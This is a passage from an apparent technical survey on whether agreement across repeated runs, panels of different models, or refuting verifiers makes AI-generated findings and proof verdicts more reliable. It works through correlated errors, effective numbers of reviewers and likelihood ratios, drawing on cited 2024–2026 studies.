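If the reviewer instead affirms real and false findings alike with probability 0.95, all five runs agree that the problem is real for 77% of the findings, but only 30% of those are real, the same as before the vote. The reviewer seems very consistent, and only labels could reveal that its consistency doesn't help separate real findings from false ones. The number of runs that agree estimates how often the model repeats its verdict. Turning that into a chance of being right requires knowing how often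 the model gives the same verdict on false findings.

*Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026), published by Snyk, had five configurations of Claude scan ten small JavaScript applications five times each. It compared the results with the 44 problems reported by the security scanner that Snyk sells. With each configuration counted separately, 158 findings were on the scanner's list, and 134 of them (85%) appeared in all five runs. Of the 161 findings that were not on the list, only 22 (14%) appeared in all five runs, and half appeared just once.

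Part of this gap may come from how findings were matched. A listed finding counted as found if a run reported the same type of vulnerability, while an unlisted one had to recur in the same file and on the same line. Some unlisted findings may also be correct. In one application, all 25 runs reported that an attacker could slip commands into a database query, but the function only printed the query and returned nothing. All 25 runs also reported the same type of flaw in another application, where Tal and colleagues think the models were probably right and the scanner had missed it.

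The value of unanimity also varied by model. At medium effort, 81% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's listed findings and 8% of its unlisted ones appeared in every run, a ratio of about ten. For Opus 4.6 at the same effort, the figures were 100% and 60%, a ratio of less than two, though it had only five unlisted findings. Repetition gives little information about a finding when the reviewer repeats nearly everything.

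Newer models may be more likely to repeat their answers. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) asked five models three times each to identify the step at which an AI agent went wrong. One GPT-6 model gave the same answer all three times in 15 of 20 cases, and the other did so in 19. The remaining three models, which included GPT-5.5 and OpenAI's o3, did so in five to eight cases.

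### Repeated verdicts on Olympiad proofs

In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) compared consistency with accuracy on expert-graded proofs that models had written for problems of mathematical-Olympiad difficulty. Two of the three datasets used grades from 0 to 7, and only a 7 counted as correct. The third used the labels "correct" and "incorrect".

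Six models acted as verifiers: GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each at low and high reasoning effort, and four smaller open models, two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family and two from the Qwen3.5 family. Each judged every proof three times with the same prompt. The researchers reported two measures:

- *Balanced accuracy* is the average of two shares: the correct proofs that the verifier accepts and the flawed proofs that it rejects. A verifier that accepts everything gets 50%.
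- The self-consistency rate is the share of proofs that get the same verdict in all three runs.

Balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro at low effort. The open models were up to about 10 points less accurate than the two larger models, but up to 25 points less consistent. Consistency predicted accuracy poorly among the larger models, where Gemini at low effort was both the most accurate and the least consistent.

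One of the three prompts demanded a strict check of every step. With it, most models accepted almost no flawed proofs but rejected many correct ones, and the balanced accuracy of GPT-5.2 at high effort fell by 27.3 points. Naik and colleagues suggest that a model checking step by step may miss how the rest of a proof resolves an apparent gap. In the extreme case, a verifier that rejects every proof is perfectly self-consistent but has a balanced accuracy of 50%.

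The paper calls accepting a flawed proof a "false negative" because the verifier missed an error. Someone who treats acceptance as the positive result would call it a false positive, so describing the mistakes in words is safer. The open models accepted flawed proofs 13.3 percentage points more often than the larger models, on average. The two groups differed by only 1.1 points in how often they rejected correct proofs.

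The verifier often repeated a proof's faulty argument and approved it, or supplied a missing step itself and then marked the proof correct. The team used Claude Code to search for prompts that would prevent such mistakes, testing them with GPT-OSS-120B on 140 flawed proofs. A set of 12 prompts together exposed nearly all the errors, while the strictest single prompt exposed 108. One prompt made use of the model's tendency to fill gaps by telling it to repair the proof and to reject it if it needed repairs. But prompts designed only to find errors were too harsh for general use, and the harshest rejected 37% of correct proofs.

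A second search therefore looked for the prompts and voting rule with the best balanced accuracy. The resulting system makes 12 calls: five with a general grading prompt and one with each of seven specialised prompts, such as one that checks whether each theorem applies. It accepts a proof if at least eight calls judge it correct. On the ProofBench dataset, this raised Qwen3.5-35B from 75.5% to 85.2% in balanced accuracy and from 76.8% to 92.0% in self-consistency. The other open models improved too, although the team had tuned the prompts on GPT-OSS-120B alone. Some of the gap in missed errors remained. On another dataset, GPT-OSS-120B with the 12 calls still accepted 14% of flawed proofs, compared with 5% for a single call to GPT-5.2 at high effort.

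Most of the benefit came from varying the prompts. Running the best single prompt 12 times was less accurate and less consistent than running the mixed set, even though the researchers picked the single prompt's voting threshold after seeing the results. Merging the prompts into one long prompt did about as well as the original prompt.

Naik and colleagues explain that when a model is unsure, the number of accepting votes from repeated runs of one prompt tends to fall near the threshold. If each run has a two-in-three chance of accepting a proof, twelve runs give eight acceptances on average, and the proof meets a threshold of eight 63% of the time. Three repetitions of this 12-run procedure would all give the same verdict only 30% of the time.

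### Errors that repeat across runs

Tan and colleagues define a *self-consistent error* as a wrong answer that a model repeats, with the same meaning, in every one of 15 further random runs. They counted these errors on science and trivia questions for nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between runs, but about as many self-consistent errors as smaller models, or slightly more. Repeated runs may therefore reveal a smaller share of models' mistakes as the models improve.

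Semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning of a model's answers varies between runs, had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied. On self-consistent errors, where the model repeats the same wrong answer, its AUROC was 0.36 to 0.54, no better than guessing. This follows largely from the definition, because entropy is at its minimum when every run agrees, so no right answer can have lower entropy. The probability the model gave to the token "True" when judging its own answer was still somewhat useful on self-consistent errors, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.75.

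More recent models make such errors too. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 questions on finance, mostly from professional exams. They altered each question in up to ten ways, such as rewording it or reordering the options, rather than repeating it unchanged, and used three variants of each alteration. They scored the consistency of the answers from 0 to 1. The error rate was 5.8% among answers that scored at least 0.8 and 33.7% among the less consistent ones. Keeping only the consistent answers would have cut the overall error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%. But the consistent answers, about 90% of the total, still included 60% of the errors. For 78% of those errors, the model gave the identical wrong answer to every variant.

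High agreement can be much weaker evidence that an answer is right when the questions are harder. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers collected by 53 graduate students, with 50 runs per question. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of runs for 77% of the cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement for 62% of the same cases, and 36% of those answers were wrong. GPT-4.1 was more consistent but not more accurate. A small check on newer models found a similar pattern, with errors in 36% of the high-agreement answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and 20% of those from the cheaper Sonnet 4.6.

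Some of this agreement came from the layout of the questions. When Ding shuffled the answer options, GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer kept the same content for only 35% of questions, and GPT-4.1's for 56%. So it makes sense to vary irrelevant details between runs, such as the order of the reviewer's files.

Even a few errors that the reviewer repeats in every run limit what extra runs can achieve. Suppose that of the 700 false findings in the earlier example, the reviewer affirms 70 in every run and the other 630 half the time. A finding affirmed in all five runs then has a 66% chance of being real, instead of 89%. If the user doubles the runs to ten and still requires unanimity, the chance falls to 60%, because more real findings miss a vote and are rejected, while all 70 repeated errors still pass. Requiring at least eight of the ten votes raises it to 73%. But the 70 repeated errors pass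 any threshold, so precision can't exceed 300 out of 370, or 81%, however many runs the user adds.

Voting can even lower accuracy. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) points out that when a wrong answer is the most likely one, repetition increases confidence in the error. If a verifier judges a subtle proof correctly in 40% of runs, the majority of five runs is right 32% of the time, and the majority of 15 only 21%. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) found that voting over 64 runs lowered accuracy on 57% of a set of hard science questions for one small model and 66% for another. Average accuracy still rose slightly, because a few questions gained a lot. Even where agreement was highest, the two models' winning answers were right only 52.5% and 28.6% of the time.

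Repetition doesn't remove a systematic bias. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) had models grade 48 solutions from 0 to 7, using a marking scheme. Gemini 3 Pro's grades were 1.35 points too high on average in a single run, and 1.38 points too high when the researchers took its most common grade from 16 runs. Averaged over all the models, this voting raised agreement with the expert grades by about 5%, but it mainly made the grades steadier. The runs used little randomness, so voting might have helped more if they had been more varied.

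### How many runs to pay for

About ten runs seem to be enough when the votes are used to score confidence. Radharapu and colleagues tried 5 to 30 runs with model judges. For most judges, calibration was best at ten runs, and the judges tended to become more overconfident as the number of runs grew. They also varied the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is. Calibration was best at 0.7 and worst at zero, where runs hardly differ, so near-perfect agreement at zero may only reflect the lack of randomness.

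A user who wants to find more bugs can accept anything that at least one run reports, which raises recall but also produces more false alarms. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, had a model read 110 faulty functions and 150 correct ones, labelled by hidden tests. A single reading flagged 10.7% of the faulty functions. Eight readings flagged 30.0% of the faulty functions and 16.0% of the correct ones at least once, and the eighth reading still added 1.9 points of recall. In a project where one function in ten is faulty, only 17% of the functions flagged over eight readings would be faulty. *SWR-Bench* (2025) used a further model call to merge several reviews into one report, and also found that this raised recall.

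Many runs are unnecessary because the outcome is already clear. If a finding needs five votes out of five, the user can stop at the first "not real". With the probabilities from the first example, a real finding takes 4.1 runs on average and a false one 1.9. The 1,000 findings would need about 2,600 runs instead of 5,000, and every decision would be the same. Ding simulated a similar rule for majority votes, stopping once the runs had reached a consensus. This rule used an average of 20 runs instead of 50 and didn't increase the number of errors.

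A self-consistency rate is hard to interpret without the number of runs. Naik and colleagues found that the rate fell steadily as they increased the number of runs from one to seven, because more verdicts had to agree. A verifier that accepts a certain proof 90% of the time has a 73% chance of giving the same verdict in all of three runs, but only a 48% chance in all of seven.

### Agreement or stated confidence

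Asking a judge to state its confidence takes one run, so agreement over ten runs should give a clearly better score to justify the extra compute. In tests by Radharapu and colleagues, it often didn't. On JudgeBench, the vote share from ten runs had a lower ECE than a single stated confidence for four judges and a higher one for the other four. The ECE was 0.22 for the votes and 0.15 for stated confidence with the 70-billion-parameter Llama judge, and 0.10 and 0.13 with GPT-OSS-20B. The two approaches also ranked verdicts about equally well. For six of seven judges, the AUROC of semantic entropy was within 0.04 of that of stated confidence.

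Other results favour agreement, including the Brier scores that Ghosh and colleagues measured. Ding compared agreement with the average of ten stated scores, which narrows the difference in computation between the two methods. On 50 science questions, agreement had a rank correlation of 0.31 with correctness, compared with 0.21 for the averaged scores. With so few questions the difference could easily be chance, and 11 had no usable stated score. Averaging the rankings from agreement, stated confidence and the probability of "True" gave the lowest ECE, at 0.13, compared with 0.30 for agreement alone.

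None of these comparisons gives both methods exactly the same budget. A user can compare them fairly by asking for a confidence with the verdict in every run, so that the same calls produce both scores, and then testing both scores on labelled verdicts. The two methods also combine easily. CISC, a method described by Zhang and colleagues, weights each vote by the model's confidence in it and matches or beats plain voting with fewer runs.

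## Counting agreement among different models

Running the same reviewer again can't expose a mistake it makes every time. A different model may not make that mistake, so many systems ask several models for a verdict and treat agreement as a sign of confidence. Agreement is weaker evidence when the models are often wrong about the same cases.

### The jury theorem

The mathematical case for panels goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published it in 1785. Suppose each of k reviewers gives the right yes-or-no verdict with probability p, where p is above one half, and they make their mistakes independently. If k is odd, the majority is right with probability

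sum over m from (k + 1)/2 to k of C(k, m) × p^m × (1 − p)^(k − m)

where C(k, m) is the number of ways to choose m reviewers out of k. If each reviewer is right 80% of the time, a majority of five is right 94% of the time and a majority of nine 98%. The figure approaches 100% as the panel grows.

Reviewers are independent if, when one gets a case wrong, the others are no more likely than usual to get it wrong too. Independent reviewers can still agree often, because good reviewers are usually right. If all the reviewers fail on the same cases, a panel of any size is right 80% of the time, the same as a single reviewer.

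### The effective number of reviewers

Real panels fall between these extremes, and the correlation of errors, r, measures where. To calculate it for two reviewers, the analyst marks each of their verdicts 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, then correlates the two lists. The result is 0 for independent errors and 1 if both reviewers are wrong on exactly the same cases. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the identity that links r to the two error rates, p₁ and p₂:

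share of cases both get wrong = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Two reviewers who are each wrong on 20% of cases are both wrong on 4% of cases if the correlation between their errors (r) is 0, but on 10% if it is 0.39.

Correlation also makes the share of wrong votes vary more from case to case. For k reviewers with the same error rate p, the variance of that share is p(1 − p)/k × (1 + (k − 1) × r). For n independent reviewers it is p(1 − p)/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent reviewers that the panel is worth:

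effective number = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Five reviewers with r = 0.39 are equivalent to 5 ÷ 2.56, or 1.95, independent reviewers. Nine are equivalent to 2.18, and a panel of any size stays below 1/r, or about 2.6. The formula comes from the survey statistician Leslie Kish. The same correction reduced 1,000 findings from 50 pull requests to about 208 independent ones.

The effective number doesn't give the probability that a verdict is right. In the invented set of 1,000 findings, 300 are real, and two reviewers each accept 90% of the real findings and 30% of the false ones. Of the findings that one reviewer accepts, 56% are real. Requiring both to accept raises this to 79% if their errors are independent among the real findings and among the false ones. If r is 0.39 in each group, it rises only to 68%, about half the gain.

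### Nine judges worth two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured r for nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The main test used 1,000 pairs of sentences from the MNLI dataset. For each pair, the models judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common answer counted as correct. Kohli repeated the test on three other datasets.

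| Task | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Predicted for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing between two explanations (AlphaNLI) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the better of two answers (RewardBench) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

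On MNLI, r averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60 between pairs of models. The panel beat its best member by 0.2 points, a difference well within chance, and did worse than its best member on the other datasets. For six of the nine judges, removing that judge alone raised the panel's accuracy.

All nine judges agreed on 319 of the MNLI items and were right on 290 of them, or 90.9%. If their errors had been independent, with the same error rates, their unanimous verdicts would have been right 99.99% of the time. Unanimity was still informative, since the panel was right only 63.1% of the time when any judge dissented.

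Rewording the prompt, reordering the labels and adding randomness barely changed the number of effective votes, which stayed between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 1.94. Ten human labels, drawn at random for each item, were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 votes on the three datasets with human labels, so the items themselves don't cause everyone to make the same mistakes. But that estimate treats the people as interchangeable and would miss errors that particular people tend to share.

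### Shared errors or hard questions

Some correlation is unavoidable because every judge makes more mistakes on hard items. Kohli measured each item's difficulty by how much the 100 people disagreed, and sorted the items into three groups by difficulty. For each judge and group, Kohli estimated how often the judge confused one answer with another, then simulated judges with these error rates voting independently, 10,000 times per item.

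The simulated panel was correct about 94% of the time, 22 percentage points more often than the real one. Shared difficulty explained only 6.8% of this gap when Kohli used three groups, and 13.5% with ten.

Kohli also shuffled each judge's errors among items of similar difficulty. This kept the error rates and the effect of difficulty but removed any other link between the judges' errors. The average r fell from 0.39 to 0.06, and none of the 10,000 shuffles came close to the original value.

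Human disagreement is an imperfect measure of what is hard for a model. An item that people find easy and models find hard counts here as a shared error, which seems right for someone deciding whether to trust a panel. A bigger worry is that some of the "errors" may be defensible answers, since 36 of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong were in the third of items on which people disagreed most. But doubtful labels can't be the whole explanation, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed. RewardBench, whose answers don't come from a vote among annotators, also gave a lower figure than any of the three sentence datasets.

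### Why weighting the votes barely helped

A simple majority counts every judge equally, so a better voting rule might recover some of the lost accuracy. Kohli tried three:

- Dawid–Skene estimates each judge's reliability from the pattern of votes, without labels. It assumes that errors are independent once the right answer is fixed, so a judge that shares the panel's common mistakes looks reliable. Accuracy on MNLI fell from 72.0% to 70.7%. On AlphaNLI it rose from 88.7% to 89.5%, which closed 10.5% of the gap to independent voting. This is the source of the paper's claim that established methods close at most 11%.
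- Weighting judges by their accuracy on labelled items added 0.2 points at most. The judges' accuracy on MNLI ranged only from 64% to 72%, which leaves little reason to favour one over another.
- Giving less weight to judges with correlated errors closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench but lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI to 86.2%. Kohli leaves it out of the 11% limit because it is so unstable.

At least one judge was right on 94.9% of the MNLI items, but a fixed weight for each judge can't identify which one to follow on a particular item. Choosing a model separately for each question is also difficult. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested four programs that tried to do this with 15 models. Perfect choices would have raised accuracy by 4.4 points over the best single model, but the most successful program achieved only 9% of that gain, which could have been chance.

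### Two citation checkers that agreed

When two models tend to make the same errors, a verdict they share can be barely more reliable than one model's verdict alone. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested how well models detect fabricated references in scientific papers. One set has 1,119 bibliography entries, of which 606 are fabricated or altered and 513 are genuine. Two open models, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.2, gave the same verdict on 894 entries and were right on 620 of those (69%). Across all the entries, Qwen was right on about 68% and DeepSeek on about 63%, so the shared verdicts were only about one percentage point more accurate than Qwen's overall. The correlation between the two models' errors (r) works out to about 0.56, which makes the pair equivalent to about 1.3 independent reviewers.

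Both models flagged far too many genuine entries as fabricated, Qwen 53% of them and DeepSeek 70%. Of the 274 mistakes the models shared, 244 were genuine papers that both flagged. About two-thirds of the entries that both flagged were fabricated, but so was more than half of the whole test set. If 2% of entries were fabricated, which the researchers consider realistic for a conference, only about 3% of the entries flagged by both models would be fabricated.

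Among the twelve models tested, those with similar false-alarm rates agreed more with each other. Their agreement averaged 0.54 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.34 between models that flagged readily and those that flagged sparingly. Part of the apparent confirmation therefore comes from a shared tendency to answer "fabricated".

Confidence scores didn't help find the shared mistakes. Qwen and DeepSeek both had a median confidence of 0.95 whether they were right or wrong. Qwen's average confidence was only 0.008 higher on right verdicts than on wrong ones, and DeepSeek's was only 0.001 higher, so no cut-off could separate the two kinds of verdict. Other models were better calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.04 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.05 for Claude Opus 4.7.

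In other tasks, a unanimous "yes" is more reliable than a unanimous "no". *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) describes four systems that searched company filings for financial limits set by loan contracts. Other models then read a sample of the filings in full. They confirmed a limit in 138 of 140 filings where all four systems had found one, but also found one in 16 of 220 where all four had found none. An estimated one in eight filings with a limit was missed by all four systems, so none of them could have a recall above about 88%. Because the check also relied on models, it would not reveal any mistakes they share with the four systems.

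### The case for panels

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) proposed using a panel of smaller models from different families instead of one large judge such as GPT-4. Across six datasets, the panel did better than a single large judge, showed less bias towards particular models, and cost less than a seventh as much.

Kohli replies that this compares a panel with the average judge, which a panel naturally beats because its members' quirks cancel out. Comparing the panel with the best judge is a harder test. Verga and colleagues say they compared their panel with "a single large judge", which may not be the best one available either.

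A panel that beats its average judge is still useful to someone who has no labels, because without them they can't tell which judge is best. Kohli's nine judges averaged 67.5% on MNLI, so the panel's 72.0% was 4.5 points better than picking a judge at random. Someone with a few hundred labelled verdicts can instead find the best judge and pay for one call rather than nine.

Later comparisons of panels with their best member gave mixed results. *SLMJury* (2026) tried all ten three-judge panels from its five best small models, and the top panel scored 89.61%, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German law exams, cites a study in which pooling three models raised agreement with expert marks by up to 0.15 on a version of kappa for graded scores, compared with the best member. Pooling may work better for marks than for yes-or-no verdicts, since a strict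 marker and a lenient one can offset each other.

Giving reviewers different material can also help, even if they all use the same model. In *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), three classifiers identified types of speaker at council meetings using the same model but different examples or context. Their majority verdict was right 87.7% of the time, more often than any one of them. This fits the result for proof checking, where varying the prompt worked better than repeating it.

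In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, Shu (2026) had seven models judge 3,241 solutions to short programming problems without running them. The average r was 0.28, so the seven votes were worth about 2.6 independent ones. The majority was right 82.4% of the time, but only 62.1% of the time on four-to-three votes, compared with about 86% on wider margins. The margin is useful for choosing which verdicts to check, but checking only the close votes would miss most of the errors, because 370 of the 569 errors occurred where at least five judges agreed.

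### Different companies, similar mistakes

Choosing models from different companies lowers r less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, one with 349 models and the other with 71. For each pair of models, it measured how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. The average was 42% on the larger leaderboard, where random choice would give 13%, and 60% on the smaller one, where it would give 33%.

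Models with the same developer, the same architecture or a similar size made more similar mistakes. So did more accurate models, even after allowing for those factors. A Google model and one from another company, Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two. These figures can't go into the formula for the effective number, because they measure how similar the mistakes are when both models are wrong. Two wrong models always agree on a yes-or-no verdict, so the relevant measure is how often both are wrong.

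Newer models show the same pattern. In a small test by Ding with 46 science questions, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 14 questions they both missed, compared with about five expected by chance. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 did so on 6 of the 12 they both missed, which could be chance.

Kohli found an average correlation (r) of 0.44 for the two pairs of models from the same company and 0.39 for pairs from different companies. The three most correlated pairs all paired models from different companies, with Claude and Gemini highest at 0.60. Chen's 15 models had an r of 0.53 within families and 0.46 across families on a broad set of questions. On a harder set, r was 0.40 within families and 0.38 across them.

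Lowering r may not prevent many shared mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge whether claims were true, using linear probes to read each verdict from the model's activations. Pairing models from different families lowered r from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The product p₁p₂ in the identity for joint errors depends only on accuracy, and it accounted for about half of the shared mistakes, so a second reviewer from another family is a poor choice if it is much less accurate than the alternatives.

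### Estimating r from labelled verdicts

The calculation needs a set of cases with known labels on which every reviewer has given a verdict:

1. For each reviewer, mark every wrong verdict 1 and every right one 0.
2. For each pair, find the two error rates, p₁ and p₂, and the share of cases that both got wrong.
3. Calculate r = (share both wrong − p₁p₂) ÷ √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)).
4. Average r over all the pairs and put it into the formula for the effective number.
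5. Repeat the calculation on resampled cases to get an interval, keeping findings from the same pull request together.

Suppose two reviewers judge 400 labelled findings. One is wrong on 80, the other on 100, and both are wrong on 50. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on about 20. The correlation between their errors is r = (0.125 − 0.05) ÷ 0.173, or 0.43, so the pair counts as about 1.4 independent reviewers. If the findings are independent of one another, the 95% interval for r is about 0.33 to 0.54. Kohli's estimate for nine judges stabilised after 200 to 300 items.

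Wrong labels can make reviewers' errors look correlated when they are independent, because every reviewer that gives the right verdict on a mislabelled case is marked wrong. If two reviewers err independently on 10% of cases and 10% of the labels are wrong, the measured r is 0.39, the same as in the nine-judge study. Cases that the whole panel appears to get wrong are therefore worth relabelling, along with a random sample of the others.

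The correlation has to be between errors, because two perfect reviewers would always vote the same way. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) instead correlates votes on which version of a web page or product will do better in a test. It concludes that 16 votes are worth 1.9 to 2.6 independent ones. That figure isn't comparable with Kohli's, because it counts agreement on right answers as a loss of independence.

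Calculating r separately for real and false findings is also useful. For the two citation checkers, the published rates imply an r of about 0.44 on genuine entries and 0.37 on fabricated ones. The overall r is higher, at 0.56, because both models make most of their mistakes on genuine entries. For a reviewer panel, the r on false findings shows how many false alarms a second vote would remove.

Chen proves that even exact values of r for every pair don't determine how often the whole panel is wrong. Suppose three reviewers are each wrong half the time. In one panel, either all three are right or exactly two are wrong, with all four possible outcomes equally likely. In another, either exactly one is wrong or all three are, again with four equally likely outcomes. Every pair has an r of 0 in both panels, but all three reviewers are wrong together 25% of the time in the second panel and never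 in the first. On a set of mathematics problems, all 67 of Chen's models failed together on 5.2% of questions, while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. The accuracy of unanimous verdicts should therefore be counted directly. For Kohli's 290 right out of 319, the 95% interval is 87% to 94%.

Without labels, r can't be calculated, but some shared errors can still be detected. Gorbett and colleagues ask each model about a claim and its opposite in separate prompts, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If two models accept both claims, they must share an error, whichever claim is true. Code reviewers could be tested the same way with "this function can return null" and "this function never returns null". The check gives only a minimum count of shared errors, because it can't distinguish two models that both accept the false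 claim and reject the true one from two models that are right. On three of the datasets, after the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, the check caught between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted.

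## Having other instances try to refute a verdict

Adding models to a panel removes few of the mistakes that the models share. One can instead use the extra calls to try to refute each finding and keep only those that survive. Surviving makes a finding more credible only if false findings are refuted more often than real ones, and refuters differ greatly in how well they separate the two.

### The procedure and its choices

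A typical procedure has four steps:

1. A reviewer reads the material and lists its findings.
2. For each finding, one or more refuters read the claim and the material, look for a reason why the claim is false, and return "refuted" or "not refuted".
3. A fixed rule decides how many refutations it takes to drop the finding.
4. The survivors go to a person or, where possible, to a test that runs the code.

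The refuter can start in a fresh session with only the material and the claim, or it can also read the reviewer's argument. A fresh session keeps the refuter from adopting the reviewer's framing. *More Rounds, More Noise* (Song, 2026) cites an earlier experiment with planted errors in which reviews in a fresh session had an F1 of 0.286, compared with 0.246 for reviews in the session that had produced the material. (F1 combines precision and recall, and is high only if both are.) But hiding the discussion can remove useful information. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026), three instances of GPT-5.5 debated whether claims followed from Wikipedia evidence. They were right 83.6% of the time with the full history of the debate and 78.8% without it.

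The refuter can come from the reviewer's model family or from another. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) compared how well models checked their own solutions, those of models in the same family and those of models in other families. In its tests, checks across families were often the most useful, and the benefit shrank as the two models' solutions became more alike. Stronger models tended to be worse at checking their own work and better at checking another family's.

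In *Theorist Toolbox*, Koren (2026) used such a pair for economic theory. Claude Opus 4.8 proposed mathematical results, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 tried to refute them. The pair caught three of its own false claims, including one that Koren thinks a single confident pass would have missed. Koren still treats the surviving claims as leads to check, since failing to refute a theorem doesn't prove it. The example covers one problem and has no same-family pair for comparison, so it doesn't show how much using a second model family helped.

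The reviewer's instructions also affect its verdict. A model that only has to assess an answer tends to approve it, which *Beyond Consensus* (2025) calls agreeableness bias. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) cites figures showing that judges accepted 96% of correct outputs but rejected fewer than 25% of wrong ones. One remedy is a minority veto, which rejects an answer if a few judges vote against it. Another is to tell the model to refute, but refuters also reject more correct verdicts, as happened with the harshest prompts in the proof-checking study by Naik and colleagues.

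When one refutation is enough to drop a finding, adding refuters increases the share of real findings that are lost. If five refuters each independently reject 10% of real findings, only 59% of real findings survive.

Finally, the exchange can end after one attack, or the reviewer can reply and the two can continue for several rounds.

### What surviving a check is worth

In the invented set of 1,000 findings, a cut-off of 80 keeps 700, of which 255 are real, so precision is 36%. If a verifier then passes 90% of the real findings and 20% of the false ones, about 230 real and 89 false findings remain, and precision doubles to 72%.

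The general rule is simplest in odds, meaning the number of real findings for each false one:

odds after the check = odds before × (share of real findings that pass ÷ share of false findings that pass)

Here the odds before the check are 255 ÷ 445, or 0.57. The fraction in brackets, called the *likelihood ratio*, is 0.9 ÷ 0.2, or 4.5. Multiplying the two gives odds of 2.58, or a probability of 72%.

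A second verifier with the same pass rates multiplies the odds by 4.5 again only if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. A false finding that gets past one verifier will often get past another, so the table includes a second verifier that passes 95% of the real survivors and 75% of the false ones.

| Checks | Real findings left | False findings left | Precision | Recall, among real findings raised |
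|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, only the cut-off of 80 | 255 | 445 | 36% | 85% |
| One verifier | 230 | 89 | 72% | 77% |
| Two independent verifiers | 207 | 18 | 92% | 69% |
| Two verifiers with similar mistakes | 218 | 67 | 77% | 73% |

The last row is for two verifiers whose mistakes have a correlation of 0.5 on real findings and 0.69 on false ones. Those values are plausible for two runs of one model. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimates correlations of 0.66 to 0.71 for repeated judgments by MiniMax models, and 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models. Running the same verifier twice will therefore probably give a result close to 77%, or worse.

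The original score still matters after a check. If the verifier works equally well at every score, a finding scored 95 that survives the check has a 79% chance of being real, up from 45% before it, and one scored 85 has a 60% chance, up from 25%. Rejection is evidence against a finding but not proof, since about 7% of rejected findings are real.

When real findings are rare, most of those that pass a single check can still be false. If only 30 of 1,000 candidates are real, the same verifier passes 27 real findings and 194 false ones, so just 12% of the survivors are real. Requiring candidates to pass three independent checks would raise this to 74%, but would reject 27% of the real findings.

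Strictness alone doesn't make a check informative. A verifier that passes 20% of real findings and 20% of false ones rejects 80% of all findings, yet precision stays at 36%. A strict refuter that passes 60% of real findings and 5% of false ones has a likelihood ratio of 12 and raises precision to 87%, but the system then keeps only 51% of the real findings that the reviewer raised.

Estimating the likelihood ratio requires both real and false findings that have been labelled. If a verifier passes 90 of 100 real findings and 20 of 100 false ones, the 95% interval for its ratio is about 3.0 to 6.7, so precision in the example could be anywhere from 63% to 79%. Estimating the ratio for a second verifier requires more labelled findings, because only 20 of the 100 false ones reach it.

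### What verifiers have added in tests

Measured likelihood ratios can be much lower than 4.5. Wang (2026), in *Strategic Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Architecture for Cost-Effective Code Vulnerability Detection*, tested a verifier on 262 short functions from a public test suite, 132 with a known vulnerability and 130 repaired versions. Three instances of DeepSeek-V3 looked for different kinds of problem. A small model from another family, Qwen3-8B, then read the code and all three reports and gave a final verdict.

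Without the verifier, the system flagged every vulnerable function but also 119 of the 130 repaired ones. The verifier cleared 41 of those 119 and never cleared a vulnerable function, so precision rose from 52.6% to 62.9% with no loss of recall. Part of this gain only offset false alarms that the two extra reviewers had added, since a single DeepSeek reviewer without a verifier had a precision of 55.5%.

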